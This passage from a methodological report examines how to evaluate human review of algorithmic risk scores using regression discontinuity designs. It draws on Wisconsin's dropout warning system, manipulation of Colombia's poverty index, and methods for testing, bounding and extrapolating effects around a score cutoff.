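DEWS ranked students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. These rates could have been the same if nobody had ever opened the website. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results doesn't improve them unless someone acts on the prediction, for example by providing tutoring or financial support.

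A successful warning can make the system look less accurate. Suppose 65 of 100 high-risk students would graduate without help, and the label leads to help that allows another 5 to graduate. The graduation rate in the high-risk group rises to 70%, closer to that of the other groups. The problem in Broward County was the reverse, since a label could look more accurate because it increased detention.

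The Markup reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This figure can only refer to the high-risk labels, since almost all low-risk students graduated. The Markup also counts a high-risk label as wrong whenever the student graduated, although some students may have graduated because of the label.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model only on information about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. A second model also used each student's own characteristics, including test scores, attendance and race. In a test set of about 40,000 students, they compared the 11% with the lowest predictions from each model. The graduation rate was 68% in the group from the school-and-district model and 61% in the group from the full model.

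They argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, helping either group of 4,400 students produces 220 more graduates. The best way to reduce dropout would then be to direct resources to struggling schools. Five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that help works equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate will graduate if helped. There are about 1,700 such students in the group chosen by the full model and 1,400 in the school-based group, so help would produce about 215 more graduates in the first group and 175 in the second. Individual scores would then be worth having. But students in the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, so they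 may be easier to help. Determining which is right requires data on what the help achieves.

A school-based score also gives every student in the same year at a school the same number. A state can use it to distribute money, but it doesn't help a counsellor choose which students to see. It also misses struggling students at successful schools.

### After the labels disappeared

The Markup published an investigation of DEWS in 2023. On October 12 of that year, the department removed the scores and labels from its website and told schools to rely on local data while it evaluated the system's future. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) presented their study at a conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2025 and drew the same cautious conclusion about graduation.

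The withdrawal could let researchers check for a jump in graduation at the old cutoffs among students whose labels nobody saw, if the state still calculates the scores or can reconstruct them. There should be no jump, as with the silent scores at Stanford. The first students to finish eighth grade after the withdrawal are due to graduate in 2028.

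## Manipulated scores: Colombia's poverty index

The usual checks found no sign that anyone had manipulated the Wisconsin dropout scores. In Colombia, someone, most likely local officials, lowered the poverty scores of about three million people so that they would qualify for welfare programmes. This case concerns eligibility rather than human review, and the score came from a fixed formula rather than a trained model. It is useful because the manipulation is well documented and the same thing can happen wherever people know how to move a score across a cutoff.

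### How the bunching appeared

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households for a Census of the Poor called SISBEN. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and demographics into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits such as housing improvements. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

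Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for *bunching*, a pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a cutoff. An earlier draft, Camacho and Conover (2010), uses records of about 18 million people in urban areas. It estimates how far the density of scores drops at 47 in each year, apparently in percentage points of that year's interviews per point of score:

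| Year | Drop at the cutoff | Year | Drop at the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 0.03 | 1999 | 1.21 |
| 1995 | 0.08 | 2000 | 1.42 |
| 1996 | 0.08 | 2001 | 1.68 |
| 1997 | 0.02 | 2002 | 1.57 |
| 1998 | 0.87 | 2003 | 1.55 |

If people were spread evenly across the scores, each score would hold about 1% of them. The drops up to 1997 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the later ones are highly significant.

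Municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet sometime after July 1997. The bunching appeared the next year. The timing alone doesn't prove that officials were responsible, because families were also learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview.

The interview answers are stronger evidence of manipulation. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously repetitive answers, meaning that their families matched another family in the same municipality and month on all four components of the score. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. These people lived in different neighbourhoods,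 so the matches can't have come from neighbours copying each other's answers.

The bunching was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before a vote. This is consistent with politicians using the scores to win support, although the estimate uses only 132 observations.

Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but it wouldn't make scores pile up exactly at 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything from a low score, and found no bunching.

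They also recalculated the census scores from the stored answers, and the recalculated scores bunched at 47 too. Most of the cheating therefore happened in the answers, and the software correctly calculated scores from those false answers. An auditor who checked only whether each score followed from its inputs would have missed most of the cheating.

### Who could do the same in a review system

Applicants who learn a formula can change what they report. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombians who hid their assets or borrowed children for the interview. Keeping the formula secret helps but doesn't always prevent manipulation. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but a study that Camacho and Conover cite still found individuals manipulating the new version. Staff can also work out how a tool behaves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and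 Guha, 2023) cites research in which Allegheny's call screeners, who knew little about how their tool worked, played a "game" together to learn more about it.

Caseworkers are often better placed than applicants to manipulate a score, because they enter the inputs and see the result. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around the American pretrial system. In Virginia, pretrial officers fill in a risk checklist for each defendant, and the system recommends release or detention. One officer described revisiting the inputs for employment and history of drug abuse when a defendant is close to a different recommendation: "I will go back and play with it and change it". The officer said that the change usually didn't affect the recommendation, and that when it did, the officer kept it only if it seemed legitimate.

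Loose definitions make inputs easy to change. At one Virginia agency, an officer told Riley that 20 hours of work a week counted as employment, and another said 30. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. An officer who changes an input instead gets the same result without using up that allowance or writing a justification. A researcher would then count the officer as having followed the recommendation, so the recorded override rate would be too low.

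Staff may alter inputs for good reasons. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a child welfare agency where a child's score on a mental health assessment also determined how much the foster parents were paid. Saxena and Guha report that caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise the payments, and that new staff learned to do this from experienced ones. Whatever the motive, a cutoff study fails if the people whose scores staff changed differ from the rest.

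In a review system, a caseworker may lower a score to avoid paperwork or raise it to get a second opinion on a worrying case.

Managers can move the cutoff instead of changing the scores. Suppose a manager sets the cutoff each morning after seeing that day's scores. Choosing it so that the team gets 20 cases is fairly harmless, because the choice depends on the number of cases and not on who the applicants are. But the manager might also raise the cutoff from 70 to 71 to spare a favoured applicant who scored 70.5. If this happens often, favoured applicants collect just below the daily cutoff, even though no one has changed a score. A researcher would need to know what the cutoff was before the manager looked at the scores.

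### Influence and precise control

People influence almost every score that matters to them, but this alone doesn't invalidate a regression discontinuity design. Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, illustrate this with an exam on which a mark of 50% earns a scholarship that only some students know about.

Suppose half the questions are so easy that anyone who checks their work will get them right. The students who know about the scholarship check their answers and are certain to pass. The students who barely fail are then all ones who didn't know about it, so they are a poor comparison group for those who barely pass. If the questions are hard, the informed students can study more to raise their marks, but they can't control them exactly. Whether a student near 50% passes then depends on luck, so the comparison is fair.

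The general argument uses Bayes' rule. Let w be a type of person, such as "knows about the scholarship and is good at maths". Among people with score s,

share of type w = f(s | w) × Pr(w) ÷ f(s),

where f(s | w) is the density of scores within that type, Pr(w) is the type's share of the whole population and f(s) is the overall density. If no type's density has a break at the cutoff, the mix of types has no break there either. Effort can shift a type's whole distribution upwards without creating a break. Precise control creates one, because people of that type avoid the side they don't want.

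Elections to the US House of Representatives and roll-call votes within it illustrate both situations. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, found no jump in the density of vote shares at 50% in House elections, where parties campaign hard but can't fix the exact count. The same test found strong evidence of manipulation in roll-call votes on bills, where members can bargain over their votes and see whether others keep their word.

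The Virginia officer who re-enters answers and watches the recommendation change can control the score precisely, while a claimant who pays off a debt, hoping to look less risky to a model with hundreds of inputs, can only influence it. An agency could reduce the officer's control by showing the result only after the inputs are locked. This would help little with a short checklist, because an officer can add up the points in advance.

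### What the density test can miss

The density test works best when everyone who manipulates a score moves it the same way. In McCrary's example of how it can fail, summer school helps half of the students and harms the other half, so its average effect is zero. Teachers know which students would benefit, so they fail some who barely passed but would be helped, and pass an equal number who barely failed but would be harmed. The density stays smooth, but summer school appears to help on average.

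Caseworkers could distort a study of review in the same way. Suppose there are 100 cases on each side of the cutoff, and 20% on each side would end in an error without review. Caseworkers raise the scores of 10 worrying cases from below the cutoff, half of which would end in an error, and lower the scores of 10 cases from above that would have no errors. Without review, there would then be 25 errors above the cutoff and 15 below. If review halves the errors above the cutoff, 12.5 remain. The error rate is then only 2.5 percentage points lower above the cutoff than below it, although review would have lowered it by 10 points if nobody had changed the scores.

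A balance check might detect this if the files record what made the 10 cases worrying, but it won't if the caseworker learned it by phone and didn't write it down.

The test can also give a false alarm. If teachers give extra marks to randomly chosen students who barely failed, the density jumps at the cutoff, but the students on either side remain comparable.

Even when all the manipulation runs one way, the test often has too little data to find it. The test estimates θ, the logarithm of the density just above the cutoff divided by the density just below it. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, objects that researchers treat a nonsignificant θ as proof that nobody manipulated the scores. The proposed remedy is an *equivalence test*, which makes the researcher show that any jump is small. The researcher first decides what ratio of densities would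 be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole of the interval

θ ± 1.645 × standard error

lies within that limit. Suppose θ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The ordinary test finds nothing, since the estimate is only half its standard error. But the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.43, which means that the density above the cutoff could be anywhere from 20% lower to 54% higher than the density below. A researcher who had set the limit at 50% couldn't rule out a jump that matters.

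Fitzgerald ran 45 such tests on data from 36 published studies. Over 44% of the tests couldn't rule out a jump of 50%. In the 2024 draft, Fitzgerald concludes that meaningful manipulation is still widespread. That goes too far, because failing to rule out manipulation doesn't show that it happened. In the abstract of a later version, Fitzgerald (2025) says more carefully that many published studies can't rule out meaningful manipulation.

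Whole-number scores such as Allegheny's are harder to test for manipulation because the standard tests assume a continuous score. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) proposes an alternative for such scores.

### Bounds when manipulation runs one way

Researchers commonly go ahead with the analysis if the density test finds no jump and abandon the cutoff if it finds one. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, criticise both habits because a test may miss serious manipulation and data with some manipulation may still be informative. Their method uses the size of the density jump to calculate how wrong the estimate could be.

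Suppose that caseworkers raise some scores to get a review and never lower any. Some cases will then end up above the cutoff whatever happens, because a caseworker would raise their scores if they fell short. Call these the manipulated cases, although a few of them may have scored above the cutoff honestly. The density of all the other cases is smooth, so it must be the same on both sides. If the density is 0.8 just below the cutoff and 1.0 just above it, the manipulated share of the cases just above is

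1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 20%.

Nobody can tell which cases are manipulated, but we can work out the two extremes. Suppose staff review every case above the cutoff and none below. Just below the cutoff, 40% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 34% just above it. Of 100 cases just above the cutoff, 20 are manipulated.

- If all 20 manipulated cases are errors, the other 80 contain 14 errors, a rate of 17.5%.
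- If none of the 20 is an error, the other 80 contain all 34, a rate of 42.5%.

None of the cases just below the cutoff were manipulated, so their 40% is the right comparison. The effect of review on the unmanipulated cases therefore lies between −22.5 and +2.5 percentage points. The ordinary estimate is −6 points, but review could have done slight harm.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds depend on the manipulated share, m, and the error rate just above the cutoff, p. The error rate among unmanipulated cases is at least (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), or zero if that is negative, and at most p ÷ (1 − m), capped at 100%. For an outcome such as cost, the researcher drops the highest 20% of values to get the lower bound and the lowest 20% to get the upper bound.

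The same amount of manipulation can do more or less damage depending on how common errors are:

| Error rate just below | Error rate just above | Jump | Bounds on the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 34% | −6 points | −22.5 to +2.5 points |
| 20% | 14% | −6 points | −20 to −2.5 points |

The lower row has only 14 errors above the cutoff. Even if they all belong to the 80 unmanipulated cases, the error rate is 17.5%, which is still below 20%, so we can conclude that review helped despite the manipulation. We could no longer conclude this if the manipulated share reached 30%.

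An analyst may be able to narrow the range by reasoning about which cases were manipulated. If caseworkers raised the scores of their hardest cases, those cases probably have an error rate after review at least as high as that of the rest. The error rate among the rest is then at most 34% in the upper row, and review prevented at least 6 errors per 100 cases.

Gerard and colleagues show that the data can also reveal what the manipulated cases have in common. Suppose one office handles 40% of the cases just below the cutoff and 50% of those just above. Its share of the manipulated cases is

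(50% − 0.8 × 40%) ÷ 0.2 = 90%.

The agency would then know which office to visit, even though it couldn't say which of the files had been altered.

These bounds apply only to the effect on unmanipulated cases. They still help in deciding where to put the cutoff, because if it moved slightly, caseworkers would presumably keep raising the same cases over it, and only the unmanipulated cases would be handled differently.

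In real data, both the error rates and the 20% have sampling error, so confidence intervals are wider than the bounds. If the design is fuzzy, the researcher also has to consider what share of the manipulated cases staff reviewed. Gerard and colleagues applied the method to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where they found clear manipulation at an eligibility cutoff. They could still conclude that taking up the insurance increased the time people were covered by at least 35 days.

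The bounds depend on the assumption that manipulation runs in one direction. If some caseworkers raise scores and others lower them, the density jump reflects only the net movement, as it does when alerts change later scores in both directions. The manipulated share could then be much more than 20%, and the bounds would be too narrow. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) adapts the bounds to scores with few distinct values. This version also requires assumptions about the shape of the unmanipulated distribution, including that it has only one peak.

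### Dropping cases or using the first score

A simpler remedy, sometimes called a doughnut design, is to leave out the cases closest to the cutoff, fit lines to the rest and extend them across the gap. It can work if people change scores by only a point or so, for example by rounding.

Leaving out the scores around the cutoff assumes that the gap contains all the manipulated cases, as well as the people who remained at those cases' original scores. In Colombia, the repetitive answers were concentrated between 35 and 47, so a researcher would have to drop at least 12 points below the cutoff and an unknown number above it. The researcher would then have to extend the fitted lines far beyond the remaining data to predict outcomes, which gives up the main advantage of comparing cases that are nearly alike. Gerard and colleagues add that the result describes a hypothetical group, the people who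 would have been at the cutoff if nobody had manipulated a score.

If the system saves every entry, researchers can instead use the first score it calculated for each case, before anybody changed the inputs. This is the same remedy as for alerts that affect later scores, but here it assumes that nobody precisely manipulated the first entry. That is doubtful if applicants know the formula or if experienced staff know which answers to enter from the start. Bunching in the first scores near the cutoff would suggest such manipulation.

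This design is fuzzy because some cases cross the cutoff after the first score. The exclusion restriction may also fail, because a caseworker who removes a flag by changing an answer may still handle the case more cautiously.

An agency that keeps both the original and the final entries could count how many cases moved across the cutoff in each direction, which no density test can do. The Colombian census doesn't allow this count because it generally contains only one interview per household, and recalculating a score from altered answers gives the altered score.

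## How far an estimate extends beyond the cutoff

Even if nobody has manipulated the scores, the jump measures the effect of review only for cases at the cutoff. Whether that is enough depends on the change an agency is considering.

### Small and large changes

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year, spread evenly over scores from 0 to 100. Staff review the 3,000 cases that score 70 or more, and at the cutoff review prevents 6 errors per 100 cases. Lowering the cutoff to 69 would add 100 reviews and prevent about 6 errors. For any small move,

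errors prevented ≈ cases that change sides × effect at the cutoff.

For newly flagged cases in a fuzzy design, the effect to use is the jump in errors at the cutoff rather than the larger effect on compliers, because staff will leave some of those cases unreviewed.

Abolishing review, or extending it to everyone, changes the handling of cases far from the cutoff. The agency would have to add up the effects at all those scores, and the jump gives only one of them. Each row of this table fits the same jump:

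| Errors that review prevents per 100 cases | Lower the cutoff to 69 | Abolish review | Review everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 at every score | 6 fewer errors | 180 more | 420 fewer |
| None up to a score of 50, then 0.3 more with each point | 6 fewer | 315 more | 60 fewer |
| 6 at the cutoff, and 0.2 fewer with each point of distance from it, down to none | 6 fewer | 90 more | 90 fewer |

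Even the sign can differ. In the synthetic deferral benchmark, people did worse than the model at one cutoff but better on average.

Review can't prevent more errors below the cutoff than occur there. If the 7,000 unreviewed cases contain only 250 errors, the effect can't be 6 per 100 at every score, because review would then have to prevent 420. Researchers need stronger assumptions to say more about cases far from the cutoff, as Rokkanen (2015) points out in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*.

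### The slope of the effect

The mildest assumption is that the effect changes smoothly with the score. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, prove that the data then reveal how fast the effect is changing at the cutoff. It is the slope of the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the slope just below. The local regression from the start of the report already estimates this difference as its coefficient d, although most studies ignore it. For scores near the cutoff,

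effect at s ≈ τ + d × (s − c).

In the second row of the table, the effect is 6 at a score of 70 and falls by 0.3 for each point below that, so it is about 3 at a score of 60. Lowering the cutoff to 60 would therefore prevent about 45 errors in the 1,000 added cases, compared with 60 errors if the effect stayed at 6.

Dong and Lewbel apply the method to the Adams Scholarship, which waives tuition at public colleges in Massachusetts for students whose test scores pass a threshold. Among students within 10 grade points of the threshold, qualifying raised attendance at four-year public colleges by 8.1 percentage points. The effect fell by 1.9 percentage points with each additional grade point, probably because students with higher marks could get into better private colleges. If the threshold were two grade points lower, the effect at the new threshold would be about 12 percentage points.

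Dong and Lewbel write that a slightly lower threshold would raise the probability of attending a four-year public college by 1.9%. This is misleading because 1.9 percentage points is how much the effect changes from one grade point to the next. The newly eligible students would be 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to attend.

The same line gives absurd estimates further from the threshold. Ten grade points above it, the estimated effect is 8.1 − 19 = −11 points, which would mean that free tuition drove students away from public colleges. Estimates also get noisier with distance. If the agency's slope of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.4, the slope alone adds a margin of error of about 8 errors per 100 cases 10 points from the cutoff.

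In a fuzzy design, the effect of a flag can change with the score because review becomes more useful or because staff review more of the flagged cases. Dong and Lewbel separate the two:

slope of the effect on compliers = (d for the outcome − d for the review rate × effect on compliers) ÷ jump in the review rate.

Suppose a flag raises the review rate by 60 percentage points and prevents 6 errors per 100 cases, so review prevents 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10 errors per 100 compliers. With each additional point of score, the flag prevents another 0.3 errors per 100 cases, and its effect on the review rate grows by 1 percentage point. The benefit of review therefore grows by (0.3 − 0.01 × 10) ÷ 0.60 = 0.33 errors per 100 compliers for each point of score. Ignoring the change in the review rate would give 0.3 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5.

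### Similar cases on both sides

Cases far above the cutoff may resemble some cases below it in everything that matters for the outcome. Angrist and Rokkanen (2015), in *Wanna Get Away?*, build on this idea. They assume that the score tells us nothing more about the potential outcomes once we know certain other characteristics of a case, X:

E[Y(1) | X, S] = E[Y(1) | X] and E[Y(0) | X, S] = E[Y(0) | X].

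Researchers can then compare reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same X, however far apart their scores are. The effect at any score is the average of these comparisons, weighted by the distribution of X among cases at that score.

Suppose review prevents 15 errors per 100 complicated cases and none in simple ones. If 40% of cases at the cutoff of 70 are complicated and 80% are at a score of 90, review prevents 6 errors per 100 cases at the cutoff and 12 per 100 at 90. Every case with a score of 90 is reviewed, but complicated cases with scores below 70 show what would happen to similar cases at 90 without review.

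Angrist and Rokkanen studied Boston's exam schools, which are selective public schools with admission cutoffs. They found that, for applicants to ninth grade, the effects of attending were similar at the cutoffs and well away from them. Extending fitted curves beyond the cutoff gave either noisy or fragile results.

The assumption is harder to defend for an algorithm's score than for an exam. An exam mark partly reflects luck on the day, so students with the same ability can get different marks, whereas an algorithm's score is fully determined by its inputs. If X includes every input, cases with the same X have the same score, so none can be compared across the cutoff. If X omits some inputs, the omitted ones must not help predict the outcome given the rest, but the developers probably included them because they do. The method is more promising when the score contains accidental variation,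 such as from a delay in updating a record.

Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing cases with the same X. Errors shouldn't rise or fall with the score among the unreviewed cases or among the reviewed ones. Rokkanen uses a related approach that treats several test scores as imperfect measures of the same underlying ability and assumes that only this ability links the scores to the outcome.

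### Two groups with different cutoffs

If one office reviews cases from a score of 70 and another from 80, then at a score of 75 there are both reviewed and unreviewed cases. But the offices may differ in other ways. Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, correct for this by assuming that, without treatment, the gap between the groups would be the same at every score between the two cutoffs. The effect at score s for the group with the lower cutoff is then

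its average outcome at s − (the other group's average at s + the gap between the groups just below the lower cutoff).

Their data come from ACCES, a Colombian programme of subsidised student loans. The programme ranked students by exam results from 1 (best) to 1,000. Students ranked 850 or better qualified in 2000–2008, while a later group had to rank 571 or better. The table shows the share who enrolled in higher education:

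| Rank | Earlier group | Later group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just short of 850 (neither group eligible) | 52.5% | 66.7% | −14.2 points |
| 650 (only the earlier group eligible) | 75.6% | 70.6% | +5.0 points |

The estimated effect for the earlier group at rank 650 is about 19 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34. At their own cutoff of 850, it was 13.7 points. A direct comparison at rank 650 gives only 5 points because it doesn't adjust for the earlier group starting 14.2 points behind. Given that gap, about 56.4% of them would have enrolled without loans.

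Cattaneo and colleagues found no clear difference in how the two groups' enrolment rates changed with rank among students ranked worse than 850, none of whom could get a loan. This evidence is helpful but indirect, because the gap between the groups could narrow at better ranks. If it had halved by rank 650, the effect there would be about 12 points instead of 19. The groups also come from different years, although restricting the data to 2007–2010 gave similar results.

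An agency that wants to lower its cutoff has to predict how its unreviewed cases would turn out with review. This requires a different assumption, that outcomes *with* review run parallel in the two offices. Cattaneo and colleagues consider this assumption more demanding because it restricts how the effect can differ between groups.

Wikipedia's three flags don't meet the requirement because every edit is subject to all three cutoffs. Its language editions come closer because each has its own cutoffs, but a given score would have to mean the same thing in every edition.

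### When the gap may change

Instead of assuming a constant gap, Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, set a limit, r, on how much it may change per point of score. The gap at s then lies within

gap at the cutoff ± r × distance from the cutoff.

The student ranked 650 is 200 ranks from the cutoff. If the gap can change by at most 0.02 percentage points per rank, the gap at rank 650 lies between −18.2 and −10.2 points, and the effect of the loan lies between 15 and 23 points.

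Zhang and colleagues use such bounds to choose new cutoffs. For every possible set of cutoffs, they calculate the worst result the bounds allow, then pick the set whose worst result is best. Because the current cutoffs are one of the options and their result is known, the chosen cutoffs will do at least as well overall as the current ones if the limits are right and there is enough data. Some groups may still do worse.

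This method compares offices that use different cutoffs, and it considers only cutoffs between the lowest and highest already in use. Outside that range, there is no comparison group for estimating what would happen under the alternative. The method therefore can't support abolishing review in an agency where every office reviews its highest-scoring cases.

They applied it to 11,635 ACCES applicants in 23 Colombian departments (regions), which had different cutoffs in 2010:

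| Cutoffs | Enrolment in the estimated worst case | Extra enrolments | Eligible applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 79.4% (observed) | – | 8,971 |
| New, no restriction | 80.1% | 82 | 9,260 |
| New, no more applicants eligible in total | 79.7% | 34 | 8,971 |

The last row would interest an agency that can't hire more reviewers, but its gain looks too large. It comes from moving 49 places between departments, so to produce 34 extra enrolments, the loans would have to raise enrolment by about 70 percentage points more among students who gain eligibility than among those who lose it. Cattaneo and colleagues estimated effects of 14 and 17 points at their two cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues choose and evaluate the cutoffs with the same data, which favours cutoffs whose estimates look good by chance.

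The limits are also a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues estimate a starting value for each pair of departments from scores where both groups get the same treatment, then try multiples of it up to four. The median starting value allows the gap to change by about half a percentage point per rank, so 20 ranks from the cutoff it could be about 10 points larger or smaller than at the cutoff. At 200 ranks, the bounds would allow a change of about 100 points in either direction, which is too wide to be useful.

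### Perturbing the inputs

Many algorithms have no single score that changes smoothly. A simple decision tree might give every case one of three scores, with the cutoff between the second and third, so no case is close to it. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, instead look for cases where a small change in the algorithm's inputs would change its decision.

The method requires a copy of the algorithm that researchers can run. For each case, they put the inputs on a common scale, randomly generate many slightly different versions of the case, and run the algorithm on each one. The share of versions that the algorithm flags, p, shows whether small changes in the inputs could have changed the decision. If p is 0 or 1, they make no difference, but if p is 0.4, the algorithm flags some versions of the case and not others.

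The analysis keeps only cases with p between 0 and 1 and fits two equations:

review = g₀ + g₁ × flag + g₂ × p + error

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × review + b₂ × p + error.

The outcome equation uses the review rate that the first equation predicts from the flag and p, so staff's choices about whom to review don't bias the result. Cases deeper in the flagged region are more likely to have a flag and also differ in other ways, and including p adjusts for this. The estimate, b₁, is an average effect of review on compliers along the whole boundary between flagged and unflagged cases. As in any fuzzy design, this requires that the flag affects outcomes only through review and never prevents a review.

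This approach can handle rules with several criteria. In 2020 the US government gave $10 billion in pandemic relief to hospitals that met three conditions: many low-income patients, at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and a profit margin of 3% or less. In a simple regression, each additional $1 million a hospital received was associated with 5.6 more hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Narita and Yata found no clear effect among hospitals close to the eligibility boundary, which suggests that the simple regression mostly reflected the kinds of hospitals that qualified.

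They say this supports the concern that the money was poorly targeted. Patient numbers are a weak test of targeting, because relief could keep a struggling hospital open without bringing it more patients. The estimate also leaves out the neediest hospitals, which qualified by a wide margin.

That last limitation applies to every use of the method. Narita and Yata prove that the data can't identify the effect in any region where p is 0 or 1 throughout. The effect therefore can't be estimated for a claim that looks suspicious on every input, any more than it can for a claim with a score of 99. The method finds more places where the algorithm's decision was close, and the cases there can be quite varied, but it doesn't extend the estimate beyond them. It also needs some inputs that can change by small amounts, so it couldn't be used on Kentucky's checklist of yes-or-no questions.

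### Why review may work differently elsewhere

Reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors in high-scoring cases, because a claim with five warning signs gives them more to notice than a claim with one. But if the system rejects high-scoring claims automatically, nearly all of its rejections at the highest scores may be right, which leaves reviewers little to correct. At low scores there may be few errors to find, and a reviewer who looks at thousands of sound cases may introduce new errors.

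Attention can also change with the number and mix of cases. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues showed that people's accuracy depends on what else they see. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that produced alerts for 18% of all patients in one evaluation yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. They warn that so many alerts cause fatigue, which could undermine any benefit.

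Workload can make even a small move of the cutoff misleading. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the cutoff to 69 adds 100 reviews to the existing 3,000. With the same staff, each review gets about 3% less time. If that makes review prevent just 0.2 fewer errors per 100 cases, the agency loses 6 errors' worth of prevention among the original 3,000 cases, which cancels the whole gain from the new ones. The full calculation for a small move is

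net errors prevented = added cases × effect at the cutoff − existing reviews × loss of effect per review.

Dong and Lewbel call the absence of such changes at the cutoff *local policy invariance*. They discuss a test whose failing mark decides which pupils attend summer school. Moving the mark changes class sizes, which may change how much the pupils learn. In a review office, the condition would have to hold for the entire caseload, because the same staff review every case.

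Extending review to everyone would raise the caseload from 3,000 to 10,000. Without more staff, each case would get less than a third of the current time. None of the four extrapolation methods can predict the effect of these shorter reviews, because they all rely on outcomes under the current workload. If the agency hired more staff, it would need to know how well the new reviewers performed.

### A random sample of reviews

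Random assignment would remove the need for most of these assumptions. The agency could review a random tenth of the cases below the cutoff and skip review for a random tenth of those above it. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases at each score would then show how the effect of review varies. DWP's random control group adds reviews of ordinary requests but doesn't leave any high-risk requests unreviewed, so it allows this comparison only below the cutoff. The agency would also need to use the same independent check on reviewed and unreviewed cases to find out which final decisions were wrong.

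In the example, reviewing 700 of the 7,000 low-scoring cases would give a margin of error of about 1.5 errors per 100 cases, or about 100 errors across all 7,000. That is precise enough to find out whether reviewing every low-scoring case would remove most of the 250 errors among them, but not to distinguish preventing 60 errors from preventing 90.

Skipping 300 reviews above the cutoff is harder to justify, since it would cause between 9 and 32 additional errors under the three patterns in the table. If about a quarter of these cases would end in an error without review, the margin of error would be roughly 5 per 100 cases. The agency could then usually tell whether review prevents an average of 10.5 errors per 100 cases or only 3, which would matter a great deal if it were considering abolishing review.

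An agency unwilling to leave its riskiest cases unreviewed could use a tie-breaker design, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a direction for future work. Staff would, for example, review every case scoring above 85, none below 55, and a random selection of those in between. This would measure the effect of review for scores between 55 and 85, but not outside that range.

Even a small random sample can be usefully combined with cases near the cutoff. Narita and Yata simulated 10,000 cases, with recommendations assigned at random for 1% and by an algorithm for the rest. At several bandwidths, combining the random cases with those near the algorithm's cutoff gave smaller errors than using the random cases alone. The gain depends on the effect being similar in both groups, which the agency should check before pooling them.

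A random sample of this size barely changes the number of reviews, so it measures the effect of review at roughly the current workload. To learn what happens when the workload changes, the agency could assign different cutoffs to different offices at random and count errors at every score, including among the cases that staff would have reviewed anyway.
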